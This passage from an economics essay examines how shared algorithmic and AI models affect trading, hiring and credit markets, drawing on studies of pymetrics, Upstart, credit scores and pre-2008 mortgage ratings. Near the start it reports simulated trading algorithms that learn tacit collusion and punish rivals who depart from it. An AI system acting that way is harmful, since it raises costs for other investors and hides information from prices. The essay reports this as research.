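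Dou and colleagues simulate a financial market in which several trading programs have private information about what an asset is worth. The programs learn to trade cautiously on this information, without any agreement or communication, and earn more than they would if they competed hard. If they did, they would trade heavily and the price would soon reflect their information.

This can happen in two ways. When there is little random trading and many other investors pay little attention to information, the programs learn to hold back as long as prices suggest that the others are holding back, and to punish departures by trading heavily. In other conditions, the cause is a flaw in how the programs learn, which Dou and colleagues call over-pruning. Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's magazine, describes it as "homogenized learning biases among algorithms".

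A made-up case shows how over-pruning works. Suppose trading heavily earns 5 a day on average but loses 20 on a bad day, while trading lightly always earns 3. A program that has several bad days early on will estimate that heavy trading loses money and stop doing it, so it never collects the results that would correct the estimate. Early good luck does no lasting harm, because the program keeps trading heavily and its estimate soon becomes accurate. Programs that learn this way therefore all tend to make the same mistake of trading too little. Hedden and Raghavan found the same problem in their simulations of shared learning.

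Here the mistake is profitable if all the informed traders make it. Other investors are worse off because prices reveal less of the programs' information and trading can become more expensive. Unlike Becker's prejudiced employers, the programs don't face losses that would push them to improve. A newcomer that learned differently could probably earn more by trading heavily on the same information, at least where over-pruning is the cause. Where the programs punish departures from their shared behavior, the newcomer would face retaliation.

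Dou and colleagues' result is a warning about a possible mechanism, but it provides little evidence of how often real trading firms behave this way. Firms train their algorithms on past data, change them often and have staff who monitor them. These practices could all disrupt the pattern.

### What laboratory markets leave out

Some of the simplifications probably make the models look more alike than the firms using them would be. Ezaki and colleagues point out that their shippers all had the same prompt and the same kind of history, and differed only in their stated priority. Real companies have their own contracts, data, software and rules, so Ezaki and colleagues regard the agreement on the first day as an upper limit. The same limitation applies to Begin's ten copies and, to a lesser extent, to the ten models that Bone and colleagues ran with identical instructions.

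Other omissions make the markets look better at correcting themselves than real ones would be. In the freight market, an unreliable carrier delivered as well as a reliable one, so shippers lost nothing by trying an unknown carrier, whereas an employer can lose a lot by trying an unknown worker. Customer reviews were unbiased, appeared after every shipment and were visible to everyone, but employers see only how their own staff perform. Carriers couldn't go out of business during a bad week, while a worker may leave the occupation after a year of rejections.

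The traders and shippers in these experiments had only the knowledge their model came with and what the market showed them. They could not buy better information or collect evidence that the shared model lacks. Collecting such evidence is the most likely way for a rival to find people whom the model misjudges. The experiments are therefore better evidence about what happens when competitors rely on similar models than about whether one of them would find it worthwhile to stop doing so.

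The models tested also become outdated quickly. Kim and colleagues' hiring simulation used models from 2024 or earlier, and the trading agents ran on small open models that a large firm would be unlikely to choose. If the link between accuracy and similar errors holds, current models should share more of their mistakes, but they also make fewer of them. The chance that five models all misjudge an applicant could therefore rise or fall. Five models that err independently 20% of the time would all misjudge her 0.032% of the time, while five identical models that err 2% of the time would all misjudge her 2% of the time.

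## Hiring records from employers that used one vendor

Bommasani and colleagues obtained records from a real vendor, pymetrics, whereas Kim and colleagues assigned models to simulated firms themselves. The pymetrics records run from December 2018 to December 2022 and cover 4.2 million applications by 3.4 million people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers. The employers are in 11 industries, from finance to warehousing, and about half have annual revenues above $5 billion.

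### How pymetrics scored applicants

The pymetrics models are classifiers, not language models, and they use applicants' results on 12 or 16 short online games instead of résumés. The games are meant to measure traits such as planning, trust, processing speed and willingness to take risks. To build a model for a position, pymetrics collects the game results of at least 50 people who already do that job for the employer, and trains a classifier to tell them apart from random profiles in its database. The model scores applicants from 0 to 1, with scores nearer 1 for those who play more like the current staff.

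Applicants who score above 0.5 get a recommendation, and on average 41.8% of applications don't receive one. Employers make the final decision, and some see more detailed grades. But a position attracts about 2,400 applications on average, so recruiters are unlikely to look at people without a recommendation. Bommasani and colleagues therefore count a missing recommendation as a rejection.

Twelve of the games are the same for every position, and pymetrics reuses an applicant's results for 330 days. If someone plays badly because they are tired one evening, every pymetrics client they apply to for most of a year will use those results, so a random error becomes systematic. But most employers have models trained on their own staff, which can weigh the same results differently. Only 42 models served more than one employer, and very few applicants were assessed by the same model at two employers.

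The requirement of 50 current employees is a problem for the arbitrage argument, because economists often expect start-ups to hire the people whom established employers overlook. A start-up with ten staff can't meet the requirement, so it would presumably have to use a model that pymetrics had trained on other firms' employees.

### Racial gaps that the totals hide

Under US employment guidance, a hiring procedure has an adverse impact on a group if it selects that group at less than four fifths of the rate of the most selected group and the gap is statistically significant. Suppose a model recommends 60% of 200 white applicants and 46% of 50 Black applicants. The ratio is 0.77, but chance could plausibly produce such a gap among so few people, so it doesn't count as an adverse impact. With 100 Black applicants, the same gap would count.

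Over all positions together, the gaps in the pymetrics data are well within the limit. The guidance applies to each job separately, however, and Bommasani and colleagues found adverse impact at many individual positions:

| | Black | Asian | Hispanic | White |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applications with a recommendation, all positions together | 52.5% | 53.3% | 56.8% | 58.3% |
| Positions with adverse impact on the group | 10.6% | 5.3% | 0.8% | 0.5% |
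| Share of the group's applications that went to those positions | 25.9% | 14.7% | 1.6% | 0.8% |
| Extra recommendations there at the most selected group's rate | 11,513 | 29,320 | 647 | 1,519 |

(Reports of the study sometimes confuse applications with applicants. Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026) gives 26% as the share of Black applicants who applied to such positions, but the share who applied to at least one was 31%.)

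Totals can hide a gap between groups. Suppose a warehouse model recommends 70% of Black and 50% of white applicants, while a finance model recommends 30% and 50%. If each group applies to the two jobs in equal numbers, the models together recommend 50% of each group, even though the finance model recommends Black applicants at three fifths of the white rate. In the real data, the ratio for Black applicants was 0.94 in sales jobs and 0.65 in architecture and engineering, though the second figure comes from only eight positions.

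The true number of affected positions is probably higher. Most applicants didn't state their race, and Bommasani and colleagues left out positions where fewer than 30 people did. They also used a stricter threshold for statistical significance because they were testing hundreds of positions. Without that adjustment, 17.6% of positions had an adverse impact on Black applicants.

The games contain no names or other obvious signs of race, and pymetrics tries to remove bias from each model. In Smith's interview, Sarah Bana guesses that the games pick up behaviour that differs between racial groups for other reasons. One game measures risk tolerance by having people pop balloons, and a person close to poverty may treat risk differently from someone who has always had enough money. But she stresses that the study has no causal evidence.

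About nine in ten positions had no adverse impact on Black applicants, so many employers did not have the gap. But the employers that did had little chance of noticing it. The vendor's published audits combined all positions and found nothing wrong, and Bana says buyers tend to take an audit at face value. New York City's guidance on auditing hiring software doesn't fix this, because its worked example also appears to merge data from different positions and employers. A client that doesn't know its model passes over good Black applicants won't correct it, and a competitor that reads the same audit won't see an opportunity to hire them.

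### People rejected from every position

Bommasani and colleagues compared the records with an independence baseline to find out whether the same people were being rejected everywhere. The baseline is the rate of systemic rejection that would occur if each position kept its rejection rate but the decisions were unrelated.

The actual share of applicants who got no recommendation was higher than the baseline at every number of applications. It was 10% among people who applied to four positions and 4% among those who applied to ten. If every position rejected between 42% and 50% of its applicants and the decisions were unrelated, the share would be 3% to 6% at four applications and at most 0.1% at ten.

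If a single model had screened applicants for all positions, 42% to 50% of people would have received no recommendation, however often they applied. The actual rates are what one would expect if decisions were shared across positions in roughly 8% to 18% of cases and independent in the rest. Even this modest overlap multiplies the number of people rejected everywhere, as in the earlier example of five firms.

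These rates cover a minority of applicants, because 84% applied to only one pymetrics position. About 36,000 people applied to exactly four, and around 3,600 of them were rejected for all four. Only 522 people applied to exactly ten, so the 4% rate for that group represents about 20 people.

The excess could also arise without shared mistakes, because some applicants may be unsuited to most jobs. People who get a job also usually stop applying, so those who reach ten applications will include unusually many people whom earlier employers turned down.

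### The comparison with 108 large employers

Bommasani and colleagues then checked whether ordinary hiring shows the same excess. They used data from *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, for which Kline, Rose and Walters sent more than 83,000 fictitious applications to jobs at 108 of the largest US companies between October 2019 and April 2021. Overall, the rejections differed from the baseline by no more than chance would produce. Of the fictitious people with two applications, 58.2% heard back from neither employer, compared with a predicted 57.7%. Of those with four, 28.9% heard back from none, compared with a predicted 33.3%.

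Bommasani and colleagues conclude that the excess in the pymetrics data may be distinctive to having one vendor assess everybody. The comparison supports this less than it seems to, because Kline and colleagues designed their résumés to be about equally appealing. Employers therefore had little reason to agree on which ones to reject, whereas real applicants differ a lot. If the same 108 companies had judged 1,000 real people, some would surely have done badly almost everywhere, even without shared software.

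Bommasani and colleagues also treated fictitious applications as coming from one person if they had the same name, sex, race, clubs and a few other traits, though the addresses differed. Kline and colleagues counted calls and messages from employers to entry-level applicants in the US, while pymetrics assessed people around the world for jobs up to director level. A fairer test would compare software and human recruiters on the same real applicants.

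Becker's argument depends on employers differing in how much they discriminate, and the fictitious applications give evidence that human employers do. Distinctively Black names cut the chance of hearing from an employer by 2.1 percentage points on average, but the gap varied a lot between companies, with a standard deviation of 1.9 points. J-PAL's *Characterizing Firm-Level Discrimination in the United States* describes a similar pattern for sex, with some firms favouring men and others women, and no significant gap overall.

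### What happens if people apply more widely

A pymetrics model always gives the same score to the same game results, so Bommasani and colleagues could find out how applicants would have scored for jobs they never applied for. They picked 1,000 applicants at random and asked pymetrics to score them with all 495 applicable models, which it could do for 939 of them. Each of the 939 got a recommendation from at least 52 models, or about 11%.

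If the least fortunate person in the sample applied to ten positions with ten different models chosen at random, she would still have about a one-in-three chance of failing at all of them. At 25 positions, the chance would be about 6%.

People don't apply to jobs at random, so the researchers also ran a more realistic version. They limited each person to models that had assessed someone with whom that person had at least one model in common. This raised the average number of models available to a person from 1.23 to 145. People then needed 25 applications to bring the rate of systemic rejection below 0.1%, compared with ten if the decisions had been unrelated. This comparison is better evidence of overlap than the raw records, because the researchers fixed the number of applications and people couldn't stop applying once they found a job. But it still can't separate shared mistakes from real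 differences between applicants.

Most people whom one pymetrics model rejected could have passed at another employer, partly because the models differ and partly because the jobs do. If a woman fails the model for an analyst job but passes the one for a call centre job, passing the second does not correct her rejection for the first. A recommendation also only sends an applicant to a recruiter, who will reject most of the people recommended.

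The records also don't include who got a job, what they earned or how well they worked, so they can't show whether any employer gained by hiring people others had rejected.

The vendor, pymetrics, may have been the firm best placed to profit. Only pymetrics could follow one person across 156 employers, and the simulation shows that it could check that person against hundreds of models. It could therefore have offered its clients people who had failed elsewhere but suited the clients' jobs. That would help applicants who had simply picked the wrong employers, but it would do little for those whom the games measure inaccurately, since every model relies on the same games.

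Applying to 25 employers also adds to employers' workload. According to Stanford HAI, companies now receive nearly three times as many applications for entry-level jobs as in 2022, partly because AI tools make applying easier. If everyone applies more widely to get past the software, employers will rely on software even more to handle the volume.

### Interviewing people the model is unsure about

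An employer can look for its model's mistakes by trying applicants the model wouldn't choose. *Hiring as Exploration* (Li, Raymond and Bergman, 2025) estimates what one Fortune 500 company would lose by doing this. The company received 88,666 applications for jobs in consulting, financial analysis and data science between January 2016 and April 2019. Its recruiters rejected 95% of them on the résumé alone, and about one in ten interviews led to a hire.

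Li and colleagues trained two algorithms on the applications from 2016 and 2017, and then had them choose whom to interview from the later ones. The first picked the people with the best predicted chance of being hired if interviewed. The second added a bonus for uncertainty:

score = predicted chance + 1.96 × uncertainty

Suppose one applicant has a predicted chance of 30% with an uncertainty of 2 points, and another has 25% with an uncertainty of 8 points. The first algorithm ranks the 30% applicant higher. The second algorithm gives them scores of about 34% and 41%, so it ranks the 25% applicant higher. Uncertainty is highest for people with unusual backgrounds, because the company has few records of such people. After every 100 applicants, both algorithms learned from the results of the people they had chosen.

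| Who chose the interviewees | Interviews that lead to a hire | Black or Hispanic share of interviewees |
|---|---|---|
| The company's recruiters | 10% | 9.4% |
| Algorithm that picks the best predictions | 32% | 4.2% |
| Algorithm with the bonus for uncertainty | 27% | 24.3% |

At an illustrative cost of 500 per interview, interviewing would cost 5,000 per hire with the recruiters, about 1,560 with the first algorithm, which relied on its predictions, and about 1,850 with the second, which explored. The difference between the two algorithms had disappeared by the end of the 16 months.

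These are estimates, because the company never used either algorithm. When an algorithm chose someone whom the recruiters had rejected, Li and colleagues inferred the result from similar people who were interviewed. This would make the algorithms look too good if the recruiters had spotted weaknesses that the data don't record. The company assigned applicants to recruiters at random, and some recruiters were much stricter than others, so the researchers could check for this by comparing them. If recruiters could spot hidden weaknesses, the strict ones should have chosen better people, but the applicants they chose did no better in interviews.

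The bonus also helped when the quality of a group's applicants changed. In a simulation, Li and colleagues made Black applicants steadily stronger during 2018, until every one of them would have earned a job. The exploring algorithm detected the change early and soon chose almost only Black applicants. The algorithm without the bonus caught up much later, because it interviewed so few of them at first. A company that explores could therefore hire undervalued people while its competitors were still ignoring them, which is the advantage an arbitrageur needs. Li and colleagues warn that the gain may shrink if all firms explore, because they would then compete for the same people. That competition would also correct the undervaluation of those applicants.

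The study leaves two problems open. First, the algorithms learned from the company's own hiring decisions. If its interviewers undervalue people who trained abroad, a model that explores will select more of these people for interviews, then learn from their rejections to undervalue them too. Job performance would be a better guide, but the company had ratings for only 296 of nearly 49,000 applicants in the training data. In a small sample of people it hired, those the algorithms rated highly did at least as well as those the recruiters favoured. In *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents*, a review of AI in recruitment, Zhao and Wei (2026) caution more generally that better predictions on a company's private records don't prove that it would hire better people.

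The second is that the bonus goes to people the model knows little about, but a shared error can be about people it has seen often. For example, Asian applicants made up 58% of the company's applicants, and their share of interviewees fell from 57% with the recruiters to 43% with the exploring algorithm. If a model is confidently wrong about a large group, the bonus won't get them interviews, but a random trial would.

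### Language models as interviewers

Recent field experiments have tested using language models to collect information about applicants rather than to score what employers already have. Jabarian and Henkel (2026), in *Voice AI in Firms*, worked with a recruitment firm that randomly assigned 70,000 applicants to an interview with a human recruiter, an interview with an AI voice agent, or a choice between the two. The jobs were entry-level customer service posts in the Philippines, according to ERE's *AI Outperformed Human Interviewers in a New Field Study* (2025). Human recruiters evaluated all the interviews and decided whether to make offers.

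People who spoke to the AI agent were 12% more likely to get an offer. An earlier summary, reproduced on the economics blog Marginal Revolution in *AI-led job interviews* (2025), reports that job starts rose by 18% and the number of people still in the job after 30 days by 17%. The two increases are nearly the same, so new staff stayed at about the same rate as before. They were also no less productive. Human interviewers had evidently been missing people who could do the work, which the professional recruiters who gave the researchers forecasts hadn't expected.

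Jabarian and Henkel attribute the gain to consistency. The AI's interviews were more structured than those of many different recruiters but still adapted to each applicant, and this was associated with more information relevant to the decision. Consistency should reduce random mistakes, but it could also make the remaining ones more alike. If ten employers use the same voice agent and it never asks about experience abroad, none of them will hear about it, while some of their human interviewers might have asked.

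*Quantifying the Benefits of AI-Assisted Recruitment* (Aka, Palikot and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments on whether an AI interview reveals things that a résumé doesn't. Both ran on micro1, a recruitment platform where two of the four researchers also work. In the first, 1,108 applicants for four technical jobs completed an AI interview of 30 to 40 minutes. All the recruiters saw the résumés and an automated résumé score, and some also saw a report from the interview. A hiring manager who didn't know which recruiter had chosen whom then interviewed everyone on the shortlists. The manager passed 46% of the people chosen with the report and 29% of those chosen without it.

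The second experiment added the interview to ordinary recruitment for a junior software job with 34,493 applicants, and the pass rate rose by 20 percentage points. Both experiments' results have wide margins of error, and the second result could be due to chance.

Recruiters who had the report chose people with weaker résumé scores but stronger skills in the interview. In the second experiment, about 21% of those who took the AI interview had listed a required skill on their résumé that the AI then rated as absent. A firm competing with firms that share a résumé model would need this kind of evidence. It was most useful for junior applicants, whose résumés contain the least information. But the researchers measured whether applicants passed another interview, and they have no data on job performance.

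The experiment also provides rare data on how rejected people fared elsewhere. Five months later, LinkedIn profiles showed a new job for 21% of those who had failed the AI interview and 23% of those who had passed it. The figure was 41% for people on the final shortlist and 16% for those who never took the interview. Failing this vendor's interview therefore seems to have done little harm to people's chances with other employers. However, the comparison isn't randomized, and it provides little evidence about a market where most employers use the same interviewer.

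Three quarters of the people invited to the AI interview never completed it. Aka and colleagues also describe an experiment with about 3,000 applicants for US technology jobs, by Avery, Ip and colleagues (2026) in *A Brave New World of Hiring*. Requiring a recorded interview assessed by AI cut the number who continued by about 53%, and deterred women and the best-qualified applicants most. A rival could drop the recorded interview and attract some of the people its competitors had put off, without finding any flaw in the software.

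## Lenders and investors who bet against a shared credit model

Credit records show who repaid, so they are better than the hiring records for testing whether a rival can profit from an error that other firms share. US consumer lending is a good case to study because most lenders have long used one family of scores to judge people.

### One family of scores

Three credit bureaus, Experian, Equifax and TransUnion, collect records of most consumer loans in the United States. A credit score turns a person's record into a number that ranks borrowers by their risk of default. The Fair Isaac Corporation introduced the first credit score in 1958 and its FICO score in 1989, according to *Credit Scores* (Albanesi and Vamossy, 2024). The company says that more than 90% of top lenders use FICO scores. The bureaus launched a competitor, VantageScore, in 2006.

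Neither company has to publish how well its scores predict default. To find out, Albanesi and Vamossy took Experian's anonymised records on a million households from 2004 to 2015 and trained a machine learning model on the kind of information the scores use. Like a conventional score, the model predicted whether someone would fall at least 90 days behind on any debt in the next two years. They compared it with a widely used score, always testing on data from two years after the training data.

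The score put 41% of consumers in a risk category that didn't match their actual chance of default. The share was 26% for "superprime" borrowers, who have the best scores, 47% for subprime borrowers and 70% for near-prime borrowers, who score just above subprime. Near prime is a narrow band, so some of these borrowers were probably only slightly misclassified. But 22% of subprime borrowers behaved like near-prime ones, and another 15% behaved like deep subprime, the riskiest category. Actual default rates were 44% for subprime borrowers and 22% for near-prime ones.

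That leaves a lot of room for a rival. If a lender recovers half of each defaulted loan, it has to charge 39% interest to break even when 44% of borrowers default, but only 14% when 22% do. (Real gaps would be smaller, because someone who falls behind on one debt may still repay another.)

The score was less accurate for young, low-income and minority borrowers. Albanesi and Vamossy attribute this partly to how it weights different factors. Length of credit history explained 15% of the variation in the score but only 8% in their model's ranking. Recent credit applications and the mix of loan types also counted for about twice as much in the score as in their model. Young people tend to have short histories and apply for credit often, so their scores are lower than their actual risk warrants.

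### A lender that asked about education and work

Upstart, an online platform founded in 2012, arranges personal loans and judges applicants partly on their education and employment. *Invisible Primes* (Di Maggio, Ratnadiwakara and Carmichael, 2022) used Upstart's records on about 770,000 loans made between 2014 and early 2021, and on applicants the platform rejected. The average borrower had a credit score of 653 and paid 22% a year. Many banks would have refused such people. Di Maggio and colleagues' slides list a minimum score of 660 for a personal loan at both Marcus and SunTrust.

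To claim that a lender served people whom others overlooked, the researchers needed to know what the other lenders would have decided. They could estimate this unusually well because Upstart and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a US regulator, had developed a traditional model for comparison. This was part of an arrangement in which the CFPB gave Upstart a "no-action letter" in 2017, reducing its legal risk in using new kinds of data. The traditional model is a logistic regression on more than 1,400 variables from the credit report, plus the applicant's income and the size of the loan. It estimates each applicant's risk, converts it into an interest rate and rejects the applicant if the rate would exceed about 36%. The researchers could therefore compare Upstart's decision on each applicant with the traditional model's.

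The published version of *Invisible Primes* reports that Upstart approved 15% to 30% of the low-score applicants whom traditional models rejected, and charged them lower rates. The 2022 draft reports that people with scores below 640 who got an Upstart loan had a 70% chance of rejection under the traditional model. Both figures can be right because the first is a share of rejected applicants and the second is a share of Upstart's borrowers. Suppose the traditional model rejects 900 of 1,000 low-score applicants. If Upstart approves 20% of those 900 and 77 of the other 100, then the traditional model would have rejected 180 of Upstart's 257 borrowers, or 70%.

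The researchers also separated the effect of new data from the effect of a better algorithm. They measured accuracy as the chance that a model rates a random defaulter as riskier than a random borrower who repaid, which is 50% for random guessing. The traditional model scored 60%. Adding education, employment, the purpose of the loan and the device used to apply raised this to 64%, and Upstart's more flexible algorithm raised it to 66%, so about two thirds of the gain came from new data. Albanesi and Vamossy got a similar gain, from 85% to 91%, without new kinds of data. But they were ranking everyone with a credit record, which is easier than ranking people who all passed the same lender's screen.

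That screen also weakens one of the paper's more striking results, that credit scores had almost no relation to charge-offs (loans the lender writes off) among Upstart's borrowers with scores below 700. Someone with a score of 620 got a loan only if the rest of her application was strong, while someone with 690 could get one with a weaker application. Good screening would therefore make the two groups default equally often, even if the score helps predict default. Among the applicants Upstart rejected, the score did predict who would default on a credit card.

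Upstart supplied the data and employs one of the three researchers, Don Carmichael, although the agreement was meant to keep the research independent. The benchmark probably isn't too easy to beat. The researchers also tried a model from a bank with $200 billion in assets. It was a simple grid of credit scores and debt-to-income ratios, and it would have rejected every borrower with a score below 660.

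### What Upstart and its borrowers gained

Loans to borrowers with scores below 660 earned slightly more than loans to the rest, so on these figures Upstart wasn't growing by making bad loans. Returns on low-score loans were also about one percentage point higher for loans made in 2019 than for those made in 2018. But the calculation treats any balance still owed at the end of the data as repaid. After one year, a borrower with a three-year loan at 22% still owes about 74% of the original amount, so most of the money in the newest loans was still at risk.

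Borrowers seem to have gained too. Upstart automatically rejects anyone whose debt payments exceed half of their income, so the researchers compared people just below and just above that limit. Those who got loans because they were under the limit had fewer credit card defaults a year later and credit scores about 9% higher. A simpler comparison of similar funded and rejected applicants showed much smaller gains, which seem more plausible.

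A borrower's repayments can enter records that every lender sees, whereas in Waldman's model an employer keeps evidence of a good worker's ability from other firms. Once repayment raises the borrower's score, the shared error about her shrinks and she can borrow elsewhere. The correction applies only to her, so the next applicant with a short credit history gets the same low score as before.

Upstart rejected some applicants whom the traditional model would have approved. They were older, had longer credit histories and were less likely to have gone to college. Those who then borrowed elsewhere did worse over the next year than Upstart's own borrowers. This suggests that Upstart was right about many of them and that its competitors were left with riskier customers, a case of the winner's curse.

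### Whether rivals followed, and whether the advantage lasted

Most competitors apparently did not copy the improvement quickly, though we would expect them to if two thirds of it comes from questions that any lender could put on an application form. Slides by Chioda, Gertler and colleagues (2025) summarise research that found fintech lenders' algorithms still rely on conventional credit-bureau data, and that these lenders have not substantially expanded credit to people whom banks exclude.

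Legal risk is one likely reason. Education can be a proxy for race or class, so a lender that uses it may break fair-lending law. Upstart had its letter from the CFPB, which renewed it in 2020. In 2022, when Upstart wanted to add many new variables and the CFPB needed time to review them, the company asked to end the arrangement. Another likely reason is that a lender has to make many loans before it knows how much a degree or a type of job should count. Upstart keeps what it has learned private, and *Invisible Primes* leaves out the estimated effect of each kind of education and employment to protect the company's intellectual property.

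The paper's evidence covers only a short period of bad times. During the first months of the Covid-19 pandemic, the share of Upstart's loans that were late or had modified terms rose less than the average for online lenders, and the difference was larger among borrowers with low scores. But the government was also sending people money in 2020, which made that recession unusual. A harder test came when interest rates rose in 2022. Investors bought fewer of Upstart's loans, as the limits-to-arbitrage theory would predict for a firm that depends on other people's money, and its annual revenue fell from $842 million in 2022 to $514 million in 2023. It isn't clear how much of that fall was due to Upstart's model.

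Upstart has since recovered. Its loan volume rose 50% in the second quarter of 2026, and revenue rose 42% to $365 million, according to PYMNTS's *Upstart Loan Originations Jump 50% as It Preps Bank Launch* (2026). In November it reported slower growth and cut its forecast for the year (IT-Times's *Upstart-Zahlen* (2026)). Growth is weak evidence that its judgements are still better, because a lender can also grow by lending too generously. Upstart plans to open a national bank that would replace its partner banks as the main originator of its loans. The investors who buy the loans will keep their role, according to Pape's *Who loses when Upstart becomes its own lender?* (2026), so Upstart would still depend on their willingness to keep buying.

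### Mortgage ratings before 2008

Upstart bet that a shared model was too harsh on some borrowers. Before 2008, the models behind mortgage ratings were too generous, and people who bet that loans would go bad profited.

Banks bought mortgages from lenders, pooled them and sold bonds backed by the pools. They divided each pool's bonds into layers, with the lowest layer taking the first losses, so the top layers seemed almost riskless. Rating agencies, mainly Moody's, Standard & Poor's and Fitch, rated the bonds using statistical models of past defaults. The models used information lenders reported about each loan, such as the borrower's credit score and the size of the loan relative to the value of the house.

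Rajan, Seru and Vig explained one reason the models failed in *The Failure of Models That Predict Failure* (2015), using subprime mortgages made between 1997 and 2006. Lenders that keep their loans will look into things the reported data leave out, such as whether the borrower's job is secure, but lenders that sell them have little reason to, because buyers pay based on the reported facts.

Suppose 80% of applicants with a given score and deposit have secure jobs and default 5% of the time, while the other 20% have shaky jobs and default 25% of the time. A lender that keeps its loans turns down those with shaky jobs and has a 5% default rate, while a lender that sells its loans accepts everyone and has a 9% default rate. A model fitted to the first lender's records will predict a 5% default rate for both lenders.

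Rajan, Seru and Vig found that as lenders sold more of their loans, interest rates came to depend more on the reported facts and predicted defaults less accurately. A model fitted to the early loans predicted too few defaults among the later ones, especially for borrowers with low scores and small deposits, for whom the missing information matters most. The model was reasonably accurate at first but became wrong because lenders changed their behaviour, so more of the old data would not have fixed it.

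The agencies also underestimated how many loans could fail together. Suppose a bond loses money only if more than 10 of 100 mortgages default, and each has a 5% chance of defaulting. If defaults are independent, the bond loses money about 1% of the time. Now suppose that one time in ten, house prices fall nationwide and 30% of the mortgages default, and that about 2% default the rest of the time. The average default rate is still about 5%, but the bond now loses money about 10% of the time. The US Congress's Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission reported that Moody's eventually downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities that it had given its top rating in 2006.

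### Who bet against the ratings

A few investors saw the problem early. Michael Burry, who ran a small fund in California, read the documents behind individual mortgage bonds and began betting against them in 2005. John Paulson's hedge funds made about $15 billion on similar bets in 2007. They mostly used credit default swaps, a kind of insurance where the buyer pays a yearly premium and collects if the bond fails. Yet lenders went on making roughly $600 billion of subprime loans in each of 2005 and 2006, and the prices of the riskier bonds collapsed only in 2007, after borrowers had begun to default in large numbers.

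Bets against mortgage bonds started late. Standard contracts for insuring the bonds appeared only in 2005, and before that an investor who thought they were overpriced could do little but avoid them. The bets were also hard to hold. If a fund with $100 million buys insurance on $400 million of bonds at 2.5% a year, it pays $10 million a year, a tenth of its original money, until the bonds fail. When clients of Michael Burry, a fund manager who made this bet, tried to withdraw, he kept his position only by refusing to return their money, as Michael Lewis describes in *The Big Short* (2010).

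The most important reason, though, is probably that investors who shared the error kept taking the other side of the bets. Normally, heavy betting against an asset pushes its price down. Here, banks bundled the insurance contracts used for these bets into new securities, called synthetic collateralised debt obligations, whose buyers received the premiums and bore the losses. The agencies overrated these securities too, giving most of them high ratings, and investors who trusted the ratings bought them. In one case, Goldman Sachs sold investors a security linked to mortgages that Paulson's firm had helped choose while planning to bet against the security. The investors lost about $1 billion, Paulson's firm gained about as much, and Goldman paid $550 million to settle with US regulators in 2010.

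Even a trader who saw the error in some securities could repeat it in others. According to Lewis, Howie Hubler's group at Morgan Stanley bought insurance on about $2 billion of risky mortgage bonds. To cover the premiums, it sold insurance on about $16 billion of top-rated securities made from similar bonds. The group was right about the risky bonds, but it trusted the ratings on the other securities and lost about $9 billion.

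These trades transferred money from people who believed the ratings to people who didn't. They did very little to stop lenders making bad loans, because lenders could sell the loans as long as somebody would buy the bonds.

### A score that lenders had to use

Regulation helped to keep the ratings in use, since banks could hold less capital against highly rated bonds. In the ordinary mortgage market, a rule required lenders to use a shared model more directly. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two government-controlled companies, buy mortgages from lenders and package them for investors. By 2022 they had required one version of the FICO score, now called Classic FICO, for nearly 20 years, according to their regulator, the Federal Housing Finance Agency (FHFA, 2022). They also charge higher fees on loans to people with lower scores. A lender that thought the score undervalued a borrower still had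 to pay the higher fee to sell the loan or keep a 30-year mortgage on its own books, and few lenders can afford to keep many.

Opening the system to a second score took eight years. FHFA's *Credit Scores* (2026) gives the history. A 2018 law required the agency to create a process for approving new scores. In 2022 it approved two, VantageScore 4.0 and a newer FICO model, FICO 10T, and planned to make lenders supply both for every loan. It postponed that plan indefinitely in January 2025, and in July it decided instead to let lenders choose between Classic FICO and VantageScore. A week later, Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac were still not accepting VantageScore, according to Inman's *Fannie Mae And Freddie Mac Are Not Accepting VantageScore 4.0* (2025). They began accepting it only in April 2026, from a limited group of lenders.

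Lenders adopted VantageScore quickly. The pilot had only 50 lenders, but by the end of August VantageScore had been used in more than 9% of the mortgages that the two companies had packaged since May (Once (2026), *FHFA opens VantageScore 4.0 to all GSE lenders immediately*). In September, FHFA's director, Bill Pulte, opened it to every lender, and FICO's shares fell about 20%. The three largest mortgage lenders now offer it (Finkelstein (2026), *Pennymac adopts VantageScore as bi-merge debate heats up*). VantageScore accounted for 37% of the conventional applications that lenders created in Fannie Mae's underwriting system in September (Fannie Mae, *Credit Score Models and Reports Initiative*).

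Some borrowers score much higher under a second credit model, while others score lower. An executive at United Wholesale Mortgage, quoted in *FHFA sets target of September 2028 for full rollout of FICO 10T* (Once, 2026), described people with a FICO score of 642 and a VantageScore of 708. That difference can save a borrower thousands of dollars in fees. A loan officer quoted in the same article says that people with long credit records tend to get a lower VantageScore.

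But the lender chooses which score to use for each loan, and it has a reason to choose the higher one even if it is less accurate. Until the end of September, lenders had to subtract 20 points from a VantageScore before looking up the fee. Since 1 October both scores have used the same price grid without that deduction (Bolivar, 2026, *Pulte targets FICO 'monopolies' while lenders shift to VantageScore*). Suppose each score is right on average but typically off by 20 points, and their errors are independent. The higher of the two will be about 11 points too high on average. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac bear the extra risk, unless they raise their fees.

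This process differs from the one in the arbitrage argument. Upstart's backers lost money when its judgements were wrong, so they had a reason to care about accuracy. A lender that sells its mortgages can gain from the more generous score even if that score is wrong, much as lenders did before 2008. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac do, however, have stricter requirements than the subprime market had. The second score can also use rent and utility payments, but it draws on the same three bureaus as the first, so both may repeat a mistake in a borrower's file.

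Competition has had less effect on price so far. Pulte says FICO has raised its price by 1,800% since 2020, and Bolivar reports that in October FICO held its wholesale mortgage price at $10 for lenders in its preferred programme. Lenders should gain another choice when FICO 10T arrives. The Federal Housing Administration, which insures mortgages, will accept both newer scores from January 2027. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac plan to take their first FICO 10T loans in December 2027 and to accept them from all lenders in September 2028, though FHFA says these dates may change.

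In July 2026 Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac published past FICO 10T scores for loans they had acquired since 2013. They had already released VantageScores for the same loans, so outsiders can now check which score predicted default better, though only among borrowers whom lenders had approved using an older FICO score.

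## Credit errors and price gaps that competition left in place

When a lender sells a mortgage to Fannie Mae or Freddie Mac, it pays a fee set by the two companies and passes on the risk of default. If two borrowers' loans have the same fee but different interest rates, a difference in default risk can't be the reason.

### Price differences that risk can't explain

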